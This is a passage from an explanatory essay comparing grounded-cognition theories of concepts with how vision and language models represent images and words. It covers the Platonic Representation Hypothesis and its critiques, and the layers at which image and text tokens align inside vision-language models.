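Whether that would be enough depends on the version of the theory. In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, Barsalou (2016) puts little weight on the format of a representation and defines the central claim as neural reuse, which means that thinking about colour must partly use the same systems as seeing colour, whatever their format. Nikankin and colleagues found low overlap between picture and text circuits, which is evidence against reuse at the data positions and tests the claim more directly than similarities between vectors do. But counting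 words in a list may not require a person or a model to imagine the objects.

### Are a network's hidden layers amodal?

Researchers use the word "amodal" in several senses. In *What, if anything, can be considered an amodal sensory dimension?*, Spence and Di Stefano (2024) note that many developmental scientists apply it to perceptual qualities such as size and shape. Barsalou reports that when the neuroscientist Alex Martin asked researchers in the debate about concepts what they meant by "amodal", nearly all of them meant "multimodal". A multimodal representation that combines sight and sound may still preserve the structure of both.

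For Barsalou, an amodal symbol has an arbitrary relation to what it stands for and can function without the senses. The 1999 paper explains this arbitrariness by comparison with words. The words "blue" and "green" are no more alike than "blue" and "red", although the colour blue is more like green than red. The same would be true of amodal symbols for these colours.

Barsalou applied this to neural networks too. In a simple network, the input units act as a perceptual system and the hidden units as a conceptual one. Different random starting weights lead to different hidden patterns for the same input after training, so Barsalou concluded that the hidden patterns are often amodal and arbitrary. He made an exception for networks in which the same units represent information in both perception and thought.

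The argument moves too quickly from arbitrary units to arbitrary similarities. Suppose that one network represents blue as (1, 0), green as (0.8, 0.6) and red as (0, 1). A second network, trained from other starting weights, has the same vectors rotated by a quarter turn, so blue is (0, 1), green is (−0.6, 0.8) and red is (−1, 0). Every individual number has changed, yet the cosine similarity of blue and green is 0.8 in both networks, and that of blue and red is 0. For any rotation R,

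(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

so which unit stands for what can be an accident of training while the relations between colours are not. By the test of the colour words, such hidden patterns would not be amodal symbols. Real networks may differ by more than a rotation, and how far their similarities agree is something to measure.

Barsalou's later paper is more favourable to networks. In it, Barsalou describes multimodal compression, in which association areas reduce detailed experience to fewer dimensions, and mentions that many neural networks represent knowledge in a similar way. He does not count compressed representations as amodal symbols, because they still carry information about the experiences that produced them. On this view, a hidden layer that merges images and text could be part of a grounded theory, provided thinking also reuses the systems that process the images.

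In the same paper, Barsalou argues that a brain area can respond to both the word "dog" and a picture of a dog without holding an amodal concept of a dog, though many researchers infer one from such a response. The word and the picture could both be activating visual information, such as the way dogs move. The same caution applies to features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its response to both text and pictures shows that they share something, but not whether the shared part has a visual, a linguistic or some other structure.

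### Theories that keep an amodal core

In a classical amodal theory, the mind converts a perceptual state into a symbol in a separate internal language, and thinks by operating on such symbols. Barsalou grants that these systems are good at distinguishing a type from an individual, combining symbols without limit and forming propositions that can be true or false, all of which any theory of concepts has to explain. A photograph of a picnic does none of this, because it records only the light at each point, not which things are tables or watermelons. Barsalou therefore built simulators out of components that can combine, instead of treating concepts as stored pictures.

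Barsalou argues against amodal theories on the grounds that nobody has explained how perceptions are converted into symbols, or how those symbols come to refer to anything (the symbol grounding problem). One solution to the grounding problem links each symbol to perceptual memories, so that the symbol for "dog" brings back memories of dogs. Barsalou replies that the symbol is then redundant because the memories are sufficient without it. That follows only if the memories can also support propositions and inferences by themselves, which is the point in dispute.

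Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza proposed a middle position, which they called grounding by interaction, in *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis* (2008). They accept that people often activate sensory and motor systems when they think, but deny that this activity makes up the concept. A dog can be trained to salivate when it hears a bell, but salivating isn't part of recognising the bell. Similarly, activity could spread from an amodal concept to sensory and motor systems without being part of the concept. Mahon and Caramazza think this activity is still useful because it enriches the concept and fits it to the situation. In their account, a person who could no longer swing a hammer would still have the concept of a hammer, though an impoverished one.

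In *The amodal brain and the offloading hypothesis*, Machery (2016) also holds that concepts are amodal and reinterprets the findings that seemed to favour grounded theories. As Barsalou, a critic, describes the hypothesis, the amodal system does the conceptual processing and offloads certain tasks to the sensory and motor systems when its results have to be related to the world. The diner choosing between a newspaper and a matchbook fits this account too. An amodal system could represent the goal of hiding while vision compared the sizes. Both theories predict visual activity in that case, so distinguishing them requires tasks that need no visual comparison.

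Barsalou sees little difference between offloading and interaction, because concepts can work alone in both. He complains that supporters of amodal concepts never describe them concretely, and that they treat each failed prediction of a grounded theory as support for their own. The complaint about evidence is fair, since a grounded theory can fail without an amodal one being correct. But a similar complaint applies to Barsalou's own theory, because he can explain many of its failures by pointing out that simulations are partial and depend on context.

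The hub-and-spoke theory is harder to place on either side. Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers set it out in *Where do you know what you know?* (2007). Regions specialised for sight, sound, action and so on form the spokes, and a hub in the anterior (front) part of the temporal lobes connects them. The hub itself represents which things are alike in kind, unlike a convergence zone that only reactivates other regions. Binder and Desai, quoted in *The Neuroanatomical, Neurophysiological and Psychological Basis of Memory*, illustrate why such a representation might be needed. A pear looks much like a light bulb and very little like a pineapple, but belongs with the pineapple. A representation that combines appearance with taste, use and origin can provide that grouping, but no single sense can.

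In this theory, a concept includes the spokes as well as the hub. The semantic hub hypothesis for language models is narrower because it does not require that using the concept of an object reactivate the parts of the model that process images.

### The minimalist account

Grounded theorists have also criticised their own field. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, argue that perceptual symbol systems and its main alternative, conceptual metaphor theory, became too detailed too early. In conceptual metaphor theory, people build concepts from a few basic patterns they extract from interacting with the world. In their view, both theories include assumptions that the evidence at the time could not justify, which has led to vague terms and unsystematic experiments.

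The minimalist account keeps only two claims. The first is that people represent a concept by simulation, reactivating mental states from earlier experiences of it. The second is that they represent abstract concepts by metaphoric mapping, which draws on concrete ones. For instance, someone might think of rising prices in terms of upward movement. The account leaves frames, simulators and fixed lists of basic patterns for later research to establish or reject.

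Because the account makes fewer assumptions, it is easier to compare with a network. A researcher no longer has to find the counterpart of a frame. But the account is also easier to satisfy, since almost any reuse of earlier activity could count as simulation unless the researcher says in advance which states should return and how strongly. Friedrich and colleagues present the account as a framework within which rival theories can compete, and accept that central parts of it may be wrong. They also report that the most widely accepted position today is a hybrid, in which people use both modal and amodal formats depending on the task.

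### Abstraction by repeated transformation

None of these theories explains in detail how general representations arise from particular experiences. Barsalou's generic triangle depends on neurons that respond to any line or any corner, but he does not say how a brain would acquire them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner found a possible answer in deep convolutional networks, the family that includes InceptionV1. His *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) takes up a puzzle from John Locke, whose general idea of a triangle had to cover equilateral, right-angled and all other triangles without being any one of them. George Berkeley objected that nobody can form such an idea.

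Buckner argues that a network gets there through many small steps, a process he calls transformational abstraction. One layer detects a pattern wherever it occurs, a nonlinear step removes weak responses, and a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each area. Suppose that two copies of a corner detector look at neighbouring places. A corner on the left gives activities of (0.9, 0) and a corner on the right gives (0, 0.9), but

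max(0.9, 0) = max(0, 0.9) = 0.9

so the next layer receives the same value for both. Repeated over many layers, such steps make a representation increasingly tolerant of differences in position, size or angle that do not matter for the category. InceptionV1's dog-head neuron, which responds to heads facing either way, is a case of this. An abstract category can therefore develop from sensory input without a separate language of symbols.

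Critics can reply that the categories do not come from sensory input alone, because people supply the training labels and engineers build tolerance to position into the architecture. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) describes an experiment that partly answers the point about labels. Image classifiers learned made-up names such as "dax" for arrangements of shapes. Each name depended on a combination of shape, layout and line style, which the training never labelled separately. The networks still represented a circle in the same way across different names, and the researchers could remove the shape without affecting the layout or line style. However, the names depended on exactly these three properties, so training on them still favoured separating the properties.

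The tolerance that networks learn can also differ from what a human category requires, as the typographic attacks on CLIP showed. Buckner's argument fits perceptual categories best. A concept such as "convince" involves people's beliefs and intentions, and pooling over images is unlikely to produce such a concept.

The most serious difficulty for grounded theories is explaining how to get from an abstraction back to an example. Buckner suggests that deep networks help explain how a brain can move from examples to abstractions and back. An ordinary classifier only moves from examples to abstractions. After pooling, the value 0.9 no longer indicates which side the corner was on, so the network would need something else, such as a separately trained generator, to produce a particular triangle again.

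### Predictions for a network

Pavlick argues that a network that gives correct answers is not necessarily a model of human understanding, because it could reach them through a different internal process. Researchers also have to examine the network's representations and test whether they affect its behaviour. Psychologists wrote these theories to describe people, so any prediction about a network drawn from them is an interpretation.

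Suppose that a vision-language model answers questions in text about the colours and uses of familiar things, with no image present. A researcher has found the components that process colour in pictures and can switch them off. The theories lead to different expectations:

| Theory | What the network should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual symbols | Use some of the picture components for text, and answer colour questions less well without them | Answers stay equally good although no memorised phrases could supply them |
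| Convergence zones | Contain linking components whose loss stops a word from bringing back a visual pattern but leaves recognition of pictures intact | The linking components alone contain enough visual detail for the answers |
| Amodal symbols | Answer as well as before | Questions about categories and uses also suffer |
| Grounding by interaction | Keep the basic concept but lose sensory richness | The basic concept disappears as well |
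| Offloading | Get worse only at tasks that need a visual comparison | Tasks without any such comparison also suffer |
| Hub-and-spoke | Lose mainly colour knowledge, while damage to a central hub affects a concept in every modality | No set of components matters for the same concept across modalities |
| Minimalist account | Reuse picture components for concrete concepts, and reuse concrete concepts for abstract ones | Neither kind of reuse affects the answers |

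Transformational abstraction predicts that representations of a category will become more tolerant of irrelevant differences from layer to layer. It concerns how categories form, so it makes no prediction about this experiment.

If the model answers poorly after the researcher switches off the colour components, that alone would not show that it simulates. Those components might also process ordinary text, so the researcher would need to check that the model can still answer equally difficult questions about other subjects. A good result is just as ambiguous if the training text often mentions yellow lemons, since the model could answer from the words alone. Barsalou accepts that people also use associations between words as a shortcut.

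The order of training matters too. When a picture of a horse activates neurons in the text-trained GPT-J, vision is reusing neurons that developed for language, whereas grounded theories describe language reusing perceptual systems. An adapter model with a frozen language model therefore cannot fairly test the theory of perceptual symbols, however many neurons its pictures and words share. A fair test needs a model whose components for colour developed at least partly from images before text came to depend on them.

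## Do separately trained vision and language models come to agree?

The three views first disagree about where a shared code would come from. CLIP's loss directly rewards a shared code, and adapter models learn from captioned images, so in both cases the code could result from training on paired images and text. It could also come from the world itself, in which case a vision model trained without text and a language model trained without images should arrange their representations of the same things in similar ways.

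*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data, objectives and modalities are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

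### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues start from an idealised world, a sequence of separate events. Each event produces one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same image or the same sentence. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur close together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

If a dog and a lead each appear 10 per cent of the time, they would appear together 1 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually appear together 5 per cent of the time, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6.

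Suppose that a network receives only images and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Huh and colleagues show that, with enough data and under mild conditions, the best solution is

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

so the similarity of two vectors reflects how often the things they represent occur together. A network trained in the same way on sentences reaches the same formula. Because every image corresponds to exactly one sentence, the dog and the lead co-occur equally often in both modalities. The two networks therefore end up with the same similarities, although neither has received the other's data. The individual numbers can still differ, for example by a rotation.

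*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the result depends on the one-to-one assumption. If the caption "a car" goes with both a red car and a green one, the text treats two distinct images as the same event, and the co-occurrence counts no longer match. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof strictly covers only the one-to-one case. They suggest that when one input carries information the other lacks, agreement would rise only to a cap set by the information the two share. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech.

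"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives reasons to expect convergence in real networks. Few representations suit many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. In the paper's colour example, the colours of neighbouring pixels in small photographs and a language model's vectors for 20 colour words both arrange colours roughly as people perceive them. But colour is an easy case, because three dimensions are enough to describe it.

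Vision and language models also share more than the world their data describes. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and much of the training data for both kinds of model comes from the internet. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations.

### Counting shared neighbours

Nobody can compare the vectors of two models number by number, because they differ in length and their axes have different meanings. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each model places close together. They give n images to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each item i, V(i) is the set of k items whose images lie nearest to its image, and T(i) is the set of k items whose captions lie nearest to its caption. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

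m = (1/n) · Σᵢ |V(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

In this invented example there are five items, and k is 2:

| Item | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | desert, sea | sea, boat | 0.5 |
| Desert | beach, camel | camel, beach | 1 |
| Sea | beach, boat | boat, beach | 1 |
| Boat | sea, beach | sea, beach | 1 |
| Camel | desert, beach | desert, boat | 0.5 |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so a high score on a small set can be weak evidence that the models agree.

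Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, which gives a chance score of about 0.01. They computed the score for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and reported the highest. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. The team left open whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement.

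*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but doubts that model capacity alone can explain it. Other researchers have tested whether the result holds for larger datasets and different measures.

### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

In a small collection, a picture's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses a photograph of a car as an example. In a larger collection, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same model of car. Both neighbours are closer to the original than those in the small collection, but they no longer match each other.

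They kept the original 1,024 items and searched for their neighbours in ever larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 on the original set to 0.008 on 15 million pairs. This means the two models shared more than one neighbour per item at first, but only about one for every twelve items in the largest collection. With a single neighbour, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at 15 million pairs, but identical representations would agree fully at any collection size.

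The score stayed stable when the neighbourhood was a fixed 1 per cent of the collection, or 150,000 items out of 15 million. Two models can have many of those items in common if both place cars with cars, even if they disagree about which cars are most alike. Koepke and colleagues therefore conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine structure.

Two models' lists of ten neighbours tend to overlap less in a larger collection, so some drop was expected. To measure this effect, the researchers compared models of the same modality on the same large collections. Pairs such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Two vision models or two language models therefore share much of their fine structure.

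The fine structure might fail to match because the captions leave out details. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models on the full ordering of distances between photographs reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level between vision models. On a measure dominated by the broadest differences, it reached 83 to 92 per cent.

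One result fits the division into coarse and fine structure less well. When the team compared the ordering of distances only within each category, agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models, a higher proportion than for the whole collection. So the models share some structure within categories, at least when the captions are detailed.

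Koepke and colleagues also checked whether stronger language models agree more with vision models. On a million pairs, stronger models had no advantage when the test compared ten nearest neighbours, but the advantage returned when it compared the nearest 1 per cent of pairs. The researchers then repeated the original test on 1,024 pairs with 55 language models, many of them newer. When they ranked the models by their scores on questions about science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off instead of following the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by tests closer to predicting text. They used only four sizes of DINOv2 for vision, so the results do not show what would happen if vision models improved as well.

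### Correcting for the size of the models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher for reasons that have nothing to do with agreement. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables of similarities between all items. Even unrelated representations score above zero, and their score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, which favours wider models. Reporting the best pair of layers also favours deeper models, because they have more pairs to choose from.

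To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and then repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold t that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes

s_cal = max((s − t) / (1 − t), 0)

Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, while a larger model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and about 0.17, so the larger model scores higher before calibration but slightly lower after it.

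Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the original images and model families. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The team therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhood relationships. It is a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

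Koepke and colleagues dispute whether the agreement that survives calibration should be called "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent of the set, and in their experiments only broad categories matter at that scale. In their reading, the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that disappears both reflect the same coarse overlap. Their results on larger collections support them on this point, since agreement collapses once the neighbourhood is a much smaller fraction of the whole. Their argument does not affect the calibration itself.

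### Which kind of agreement counts

Nearest neighbours and CKA differ in two ways at once. The first is local and the second global, but the first also records only which items are close, while the second depends on how similar they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the two differences. As a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models have in common. They then made both this measure and the neighbour score stricter by giving each shared link or neighbour a weight of

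w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models after rescaling. If one distance is 20 per cent longer than the other, the weight is about 0.83 when τ is 1 and practically zero when τ is 0.01.

Without the weights, more capable models agreed more on both neighbours and trees, even after calibration. As the distance requirement became stricter, agreement weakened and rose less with capability in both cases. You et al. concluded that models converge on relations at every scale, but much less on distances.

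*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) arranges all these criteria in a lattice, which orders them by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Suppose the distances between three items are 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 3, 5 and 7 in another. The order is the same, so the models agree on neighbours and on the spanning tree, but they fail a test of proportions. In the idealised argument of Huh and colleagues, the models agree on all distances, which is the top of the lattice, but their evidence comes from shared neighbours, which is near the bottom.

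The spanning tree adds little to the comparison of single nearest neighbours. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared were of this kind. This weakens the case for global agreement on relations.

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the scale of the comparison, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues interpret the fixed number of neighbours in the same way, so the two teams mainly disagree about what counts as convergence. Shi and colleagues' measurements also show that scale explains only part of the collapse. On collections of 256 to 16,384 images, each doubling of the collection lowered the score by about a third for pairs of a vision and a language model, by about 14 per cent for pairs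 of vision models, and by less than 1 per cent for language models that differed only in their random starting point.

Their results reopen the question that calibration seemed to settle. When the researchers used the best pair of layers, the correlation between size and CKA in the LLaMA-1 family was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it, though these figures are based on only three model sizes. When they used a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. Calibrating a maximum over layers can therefore cause the loss of global agreement.

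Even the trend in shared neighbours depends on how the vectors are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues cap extreme values before comparing the vectors. In the BLOOMZ family, with a fixed middle layer, the correlation between model size and shared neighbours was 0.84 with the cap and −0.92 without it. Vision and language models clearly agree more than chance would predict, but it is less certain that they agree more as they grow, because the result can change with the preprocessing, the layer and the size of the collection.

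### Does agreement run towards language?

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, claim that convergence has a direction, with models of other modalities moving towards the structure of language. To test this, they find an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model, then the ten nearest neighbours of each of those in another model. The test succeeds if the second step returns the original item.

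Across all 638 pairs of 22 vision models and 29 language models, the test succeeded 57.7 per cent of the time when the first step used the language model and 56.6 per cent when it used the vision model. Starting with the language model gave the higher success rate in 530 of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues found larger differences for models of three-dimensional shapes.

Zhang and colleagues compared finished models and did not follow them during training, so the difference they found does not show that one model is moving towards the other. The difference also did not depend on the number of parameters, although the hypothesis is about what happens as models become more powerful. Their experiments with artificial data show that the difference can arise merely because one set of points is packed more densely. They report that it has the same direction for neighbourhoods of 1 to 50 items, but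 they prove in an appendix that the two scores must be equal with one neighbour. The result supports the claim that language models form tighter clusters more than it supports the claim that all models are heading towards language.

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, had already found an asymmetry with a different measure. Their information imbalance from model A to model B is

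Δ(A → B) = 2/(n − 1) · (average rank in B of each item's nearest neighbour in A)

A value near 0 means that neighbours in A are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that A gives no information about B. The team gave photographs to DINOv2 and five captions per photograph, joined together, to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters.

| Pair of models | Text to image | Image to text |
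|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and image-gpt | 0.40 | 0.60 |

CLIP's two encoders, which were trained on matched pairs, scored about 0.25 at best, and their scores differed less between the two directions. The separately trained DeepSeek-V3 predicted DINOv2's neighbours better than either CLIP encoder predicted the other's, but DINOv2 did not predict DeepSeek-V3's as well. The comparison also favours DeepSeek-V3 because CLIP's text encoder is much smaller, with about 123 million parameters.

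Vision and language models can evidently reach substantial agreement without joint training, but size alone does not ensure it. Image-gpt, which learned to predict pixels one after another, has more parameters than DINOv2 but agreed much less with DeepSeek-V3. Even the best value is compatible with coarse agreement. An imbalance of 0.10 means that the nearest caption belongs, on average, to an image about 5 per cent of the way down DINOv2's ranking, or rank 750,000 in a collection of 15 million.

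### From similar geometry to use

All of these measures describe how items lie relative to one another, but a later layer receives one vector at a time and multiplies it by weights. Suppose a vision model represents the kind of object with large numbers and its colour with a small one. The nearest neighbours then depend almost entirely on the kind of object, and they could match a language model's perfectly. A later layer with zero weights for the large numbers would still use only the colour and nothing that the two models share. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite research in which models behave alike although their internal representations differ.

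Model stitching comes closer to testing use. A researcher takes the early layers of one model, f, and the late layers of another, g, and joins them with a simple connector h:

output = g_late(h(f_early(x)))

If a model that joins one network's early layers to another's late layers works, the late layers can use what the early layers supply. Huh and colleagues cite successful combinations of vision and language models as evidence of convergence. But the connector between the two usually learns from captioned pictures, and the model that Gideoni and colleagues built mostly failed to name concepts missing from those pictures. If the vision and language models had already shared fine structure, a connector trained on other concepts should have worked better on the missing ones. A stricter test is to build the connector from similarities alone, without training. Huh and colleagues report that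 this has worked for text, with an encoder for one language and a decoder for another.

A successful stitch would not show that the late layers rely on the shared part, since the connector may also pass on information specific to images. Patching the shared part alone would test this directly. The researcher first uses a set of captioned pictures to find the directions that the two models share. Then, for a new picture of a red square, the researcher replaces only the component of its vector along those directions with the language model's component for "a blue circle". If the answer changes to a blue circle, and an equally large change to the rest of the vector does not have this effect, the later layers are using the shared part. Within a single vision-language model, the same exchange needs no connector because pictures and words already pass through the same layers.

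## Where images and words meet inside a model, and whether it is early enough

In a vision-language model, pictures and words pass through the same layers, so researchers can look for the layer at which the representation of a picture of a square starts to resemble that of the word "square". Their answers range from the first layer to the last third of the network. The depth matters because some layers perform a specific function for text, and a picture that reaches a usable form only after those layers cannot benefit from them.

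### The case for the middle layers

Palacios and colleagues place the meeting of images and words in the middle layers. LLaVA-7B, OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B kept over 90 per cent of their average performance on six sets of questions about images when the image tokens skipped the first six layers. When the image tokens skipped about half the network, performance fell to chance. Skipping five layers at a time lowered performance most around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision.

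Text gave almost the opposite result. Skipping just a few early layers ruined performance on language tasks, perhaps because those layers assemble words and phrases from fragments, a step that image tokens do not need.

Palacios and colleagues then tested in which layers training has the most effect. Tuning only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B on questions about images gave 98.9 per cent of the fully tuned model's performance, while tuning the other 21 layers gave 93.7 per cent. In OneVision-4B, the figures were 100.4 per cent for layers 8 to 25 and 98.0 per cent for the rest. The advantage of tuning the middle layers was largest on questions that a model cannot answer without the image.

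These results show which layers matter most for using an image, but image and text representations could match in earlier layers. The team measured this match at the last position by comparing prompts containing an image with prompts containing a caption. After tuning, the two kinds of prompt predicted each other's nearest neighbours best in layers 6 to 13 of LLaVA-7B and layers 16 to 22 of OneVision-4B. Both prompts in a pair end with the same question, which could account for some of the agreement, so the increase after tuning is better evidence of a match than the level of agreement.

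### Pictures made from words

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, worked in the other direction and searched for an image that matches a word. For the word "Jupiter", they take its vector w at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtract b, the average vector for 100 other words. They then start from a plain grey image and adjust its pixels over 600 steps to increase

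sim(Σᵢ αᵢ(pᵢ − g), w − b)

where sim is cosine similarity, pᵢ is the vector of image token i at that layer, and g is the average token vector for a grey image. The weights αᵢ favour tokens that already resemble the word and tokens near the centre.

Such a search can easily end in meaningless pixel patterns that suit only one model. To discourage this, the researchers built each image from components at many resolutions and added random shifts and noise. They also required each image to be recognisable to a different model, GPT-5, when it was asked, for example, which animal the image showed.

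At layer 1 of 34, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70 per cent of the seasons, half of the activities and 30 per cent of the celebrations. GPT-5 was given the category as a hint, which makes some of these figures less impressive, since a random guess at the season is right a quarter of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some images contained the written word instead of the thing it names, which is a link between two forms of text. Famous people were not recognisable at any layer.

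Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20, where the view of Palacios and colleagues implies the match should be best. InternVL3-8B, which the team tested only on animals, showed no such drop, so the drop may be specific to Gemma 3 or to how the search measures similarity at those layers. In any case, a failed search is weak evidence, because it may have missed a matching image.

A successful search shows only that some image matches the word, and ordinary photographs might not. Wybitul and colleagues therefore also compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In early and late layers, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In the middle layers of Gemma 3, both words were closer to white noise than to any of the fruit photographs.

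### Image tokens that hardly change

If image tokens already resemble words at the first layer, the language model may not need to change them much. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, followed image tokens through the 18 layers of PaliGemma-3B. The cosine similarity between a token's vectors in neighbouring layers stayed high for the first ten layers and had fallen only to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15.

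Small steps can still add up. A similarity of 0.91 corresponds to a turn of about 24 degrees, and four such turns in the same direction would leave a vector roughly perpendicular to the original. The researchers therefore also copied vectors from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and measured how much the output probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The KL divergence was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens.

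That contrast exaggerates the difference. The text tokens include the last position, where the model assembles its answer, so overwriting them with early vectors is almost certain to destroy the output. If the last layers rarely read the image tokens, those tokens could contain almost anything at layer 15 without much effect. Copying early image vectors into the middle layers caused a larger shift of 0.89. The experiments used only 100 to 200 images.

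Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, provide stronger evidence that most of the language model's processing of image tokens is unnecessary. They let image tokens skip this processing while keeping them available to the text tokens. This had little effect on most standard tasks, including answering general questions and reading text in images. Only a small group of tasks that depend heavily on visual detail benefited from the processing.

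These findings are consistent with the middle layers being important, because a layer can matter for reading the image tokens without changing them. Palacios and colleagues found that in LLaVA, blocking the text tokens from reading the image hurt performance at about the same depths as skipping the layers altogether. In OneVision, however, the text tokens did not need to read the image between layers 6 and 12, but performance suffered if the image tokens skipped those layers. OneVision evidently prepares the image tokens before the text tokens use them.

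### Comparing an image with text from which layer?

The strongest evidence for a late meeting came from Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP's image encoder to a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and trained only a linear connector between them. The language model stayed frozen, so sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on its text representations still described its features correctly. For each layer l, the team measured how badly the autoencoder for that layer rebuilt the image tokens:

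E(l) = (1/N) · Σᵢ |vᵢ − SAE_l(vᵢ)|²

where vᵢ is the vector of image token i and N is the number of image tokens. They also counted the active features and asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three strongest ones matched something in the picture. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) had likewise found that image and text tokens are most similar in the deep layers of a frozen language model.

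Both studies compared image tokens with text from the same layer. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared them with text from several layers. They ran about three million captions through each language model and stored the vectors for words in context at eight layers. For each image token, they then found the closest stored vectors from any of those layers. An image patch of a church tower, for instance, was close to the word "clocks" in a caption about a tower.

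Image tokens entering the language model were often closest to words from layer 8 or 16, a pattern that Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. Suppose that the vector for the word "square" is (1, 0) at the input and has become (0, 1) by layer 10, while the token for a pictured square is (0, 1) from the start:

| Layer | Word "square" | Pictured square | Similarity in the same layer | Similarity to the word at layer 10 |
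|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the picture's and word's vectors within each layer would suggest that they meet at layer 10, even though only the word's vector changed. This explains much of the disagreement between early and late findings, and it fits the evidence that image tokens change little. Fan and colleagues also found that the lengths of informative image tokens matched those of vectors in the middle layers, and that early layers sometimes worsened performance.

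The choice of measure also affects how many image tokens seem meaningful. With the new method, a judge based on GPT-5 found a meaningful description for 68 per cent of image tokens, on average across 15 models. The figure was 24 per cent with the logit lens and 32 per cent when image tokens were compared with input word vectors. The criterion was fairly lenient, since only one of five words had to relate to the patch, to an associated idea or to something elsewhere in the image.

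Two of the larger models at first scored only 33 to 35 per cent. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed these false neighbours, and roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the tokens then had a meaningful description at every layer. The team has not tested whether what it reads from the tokens affects a model's answers.

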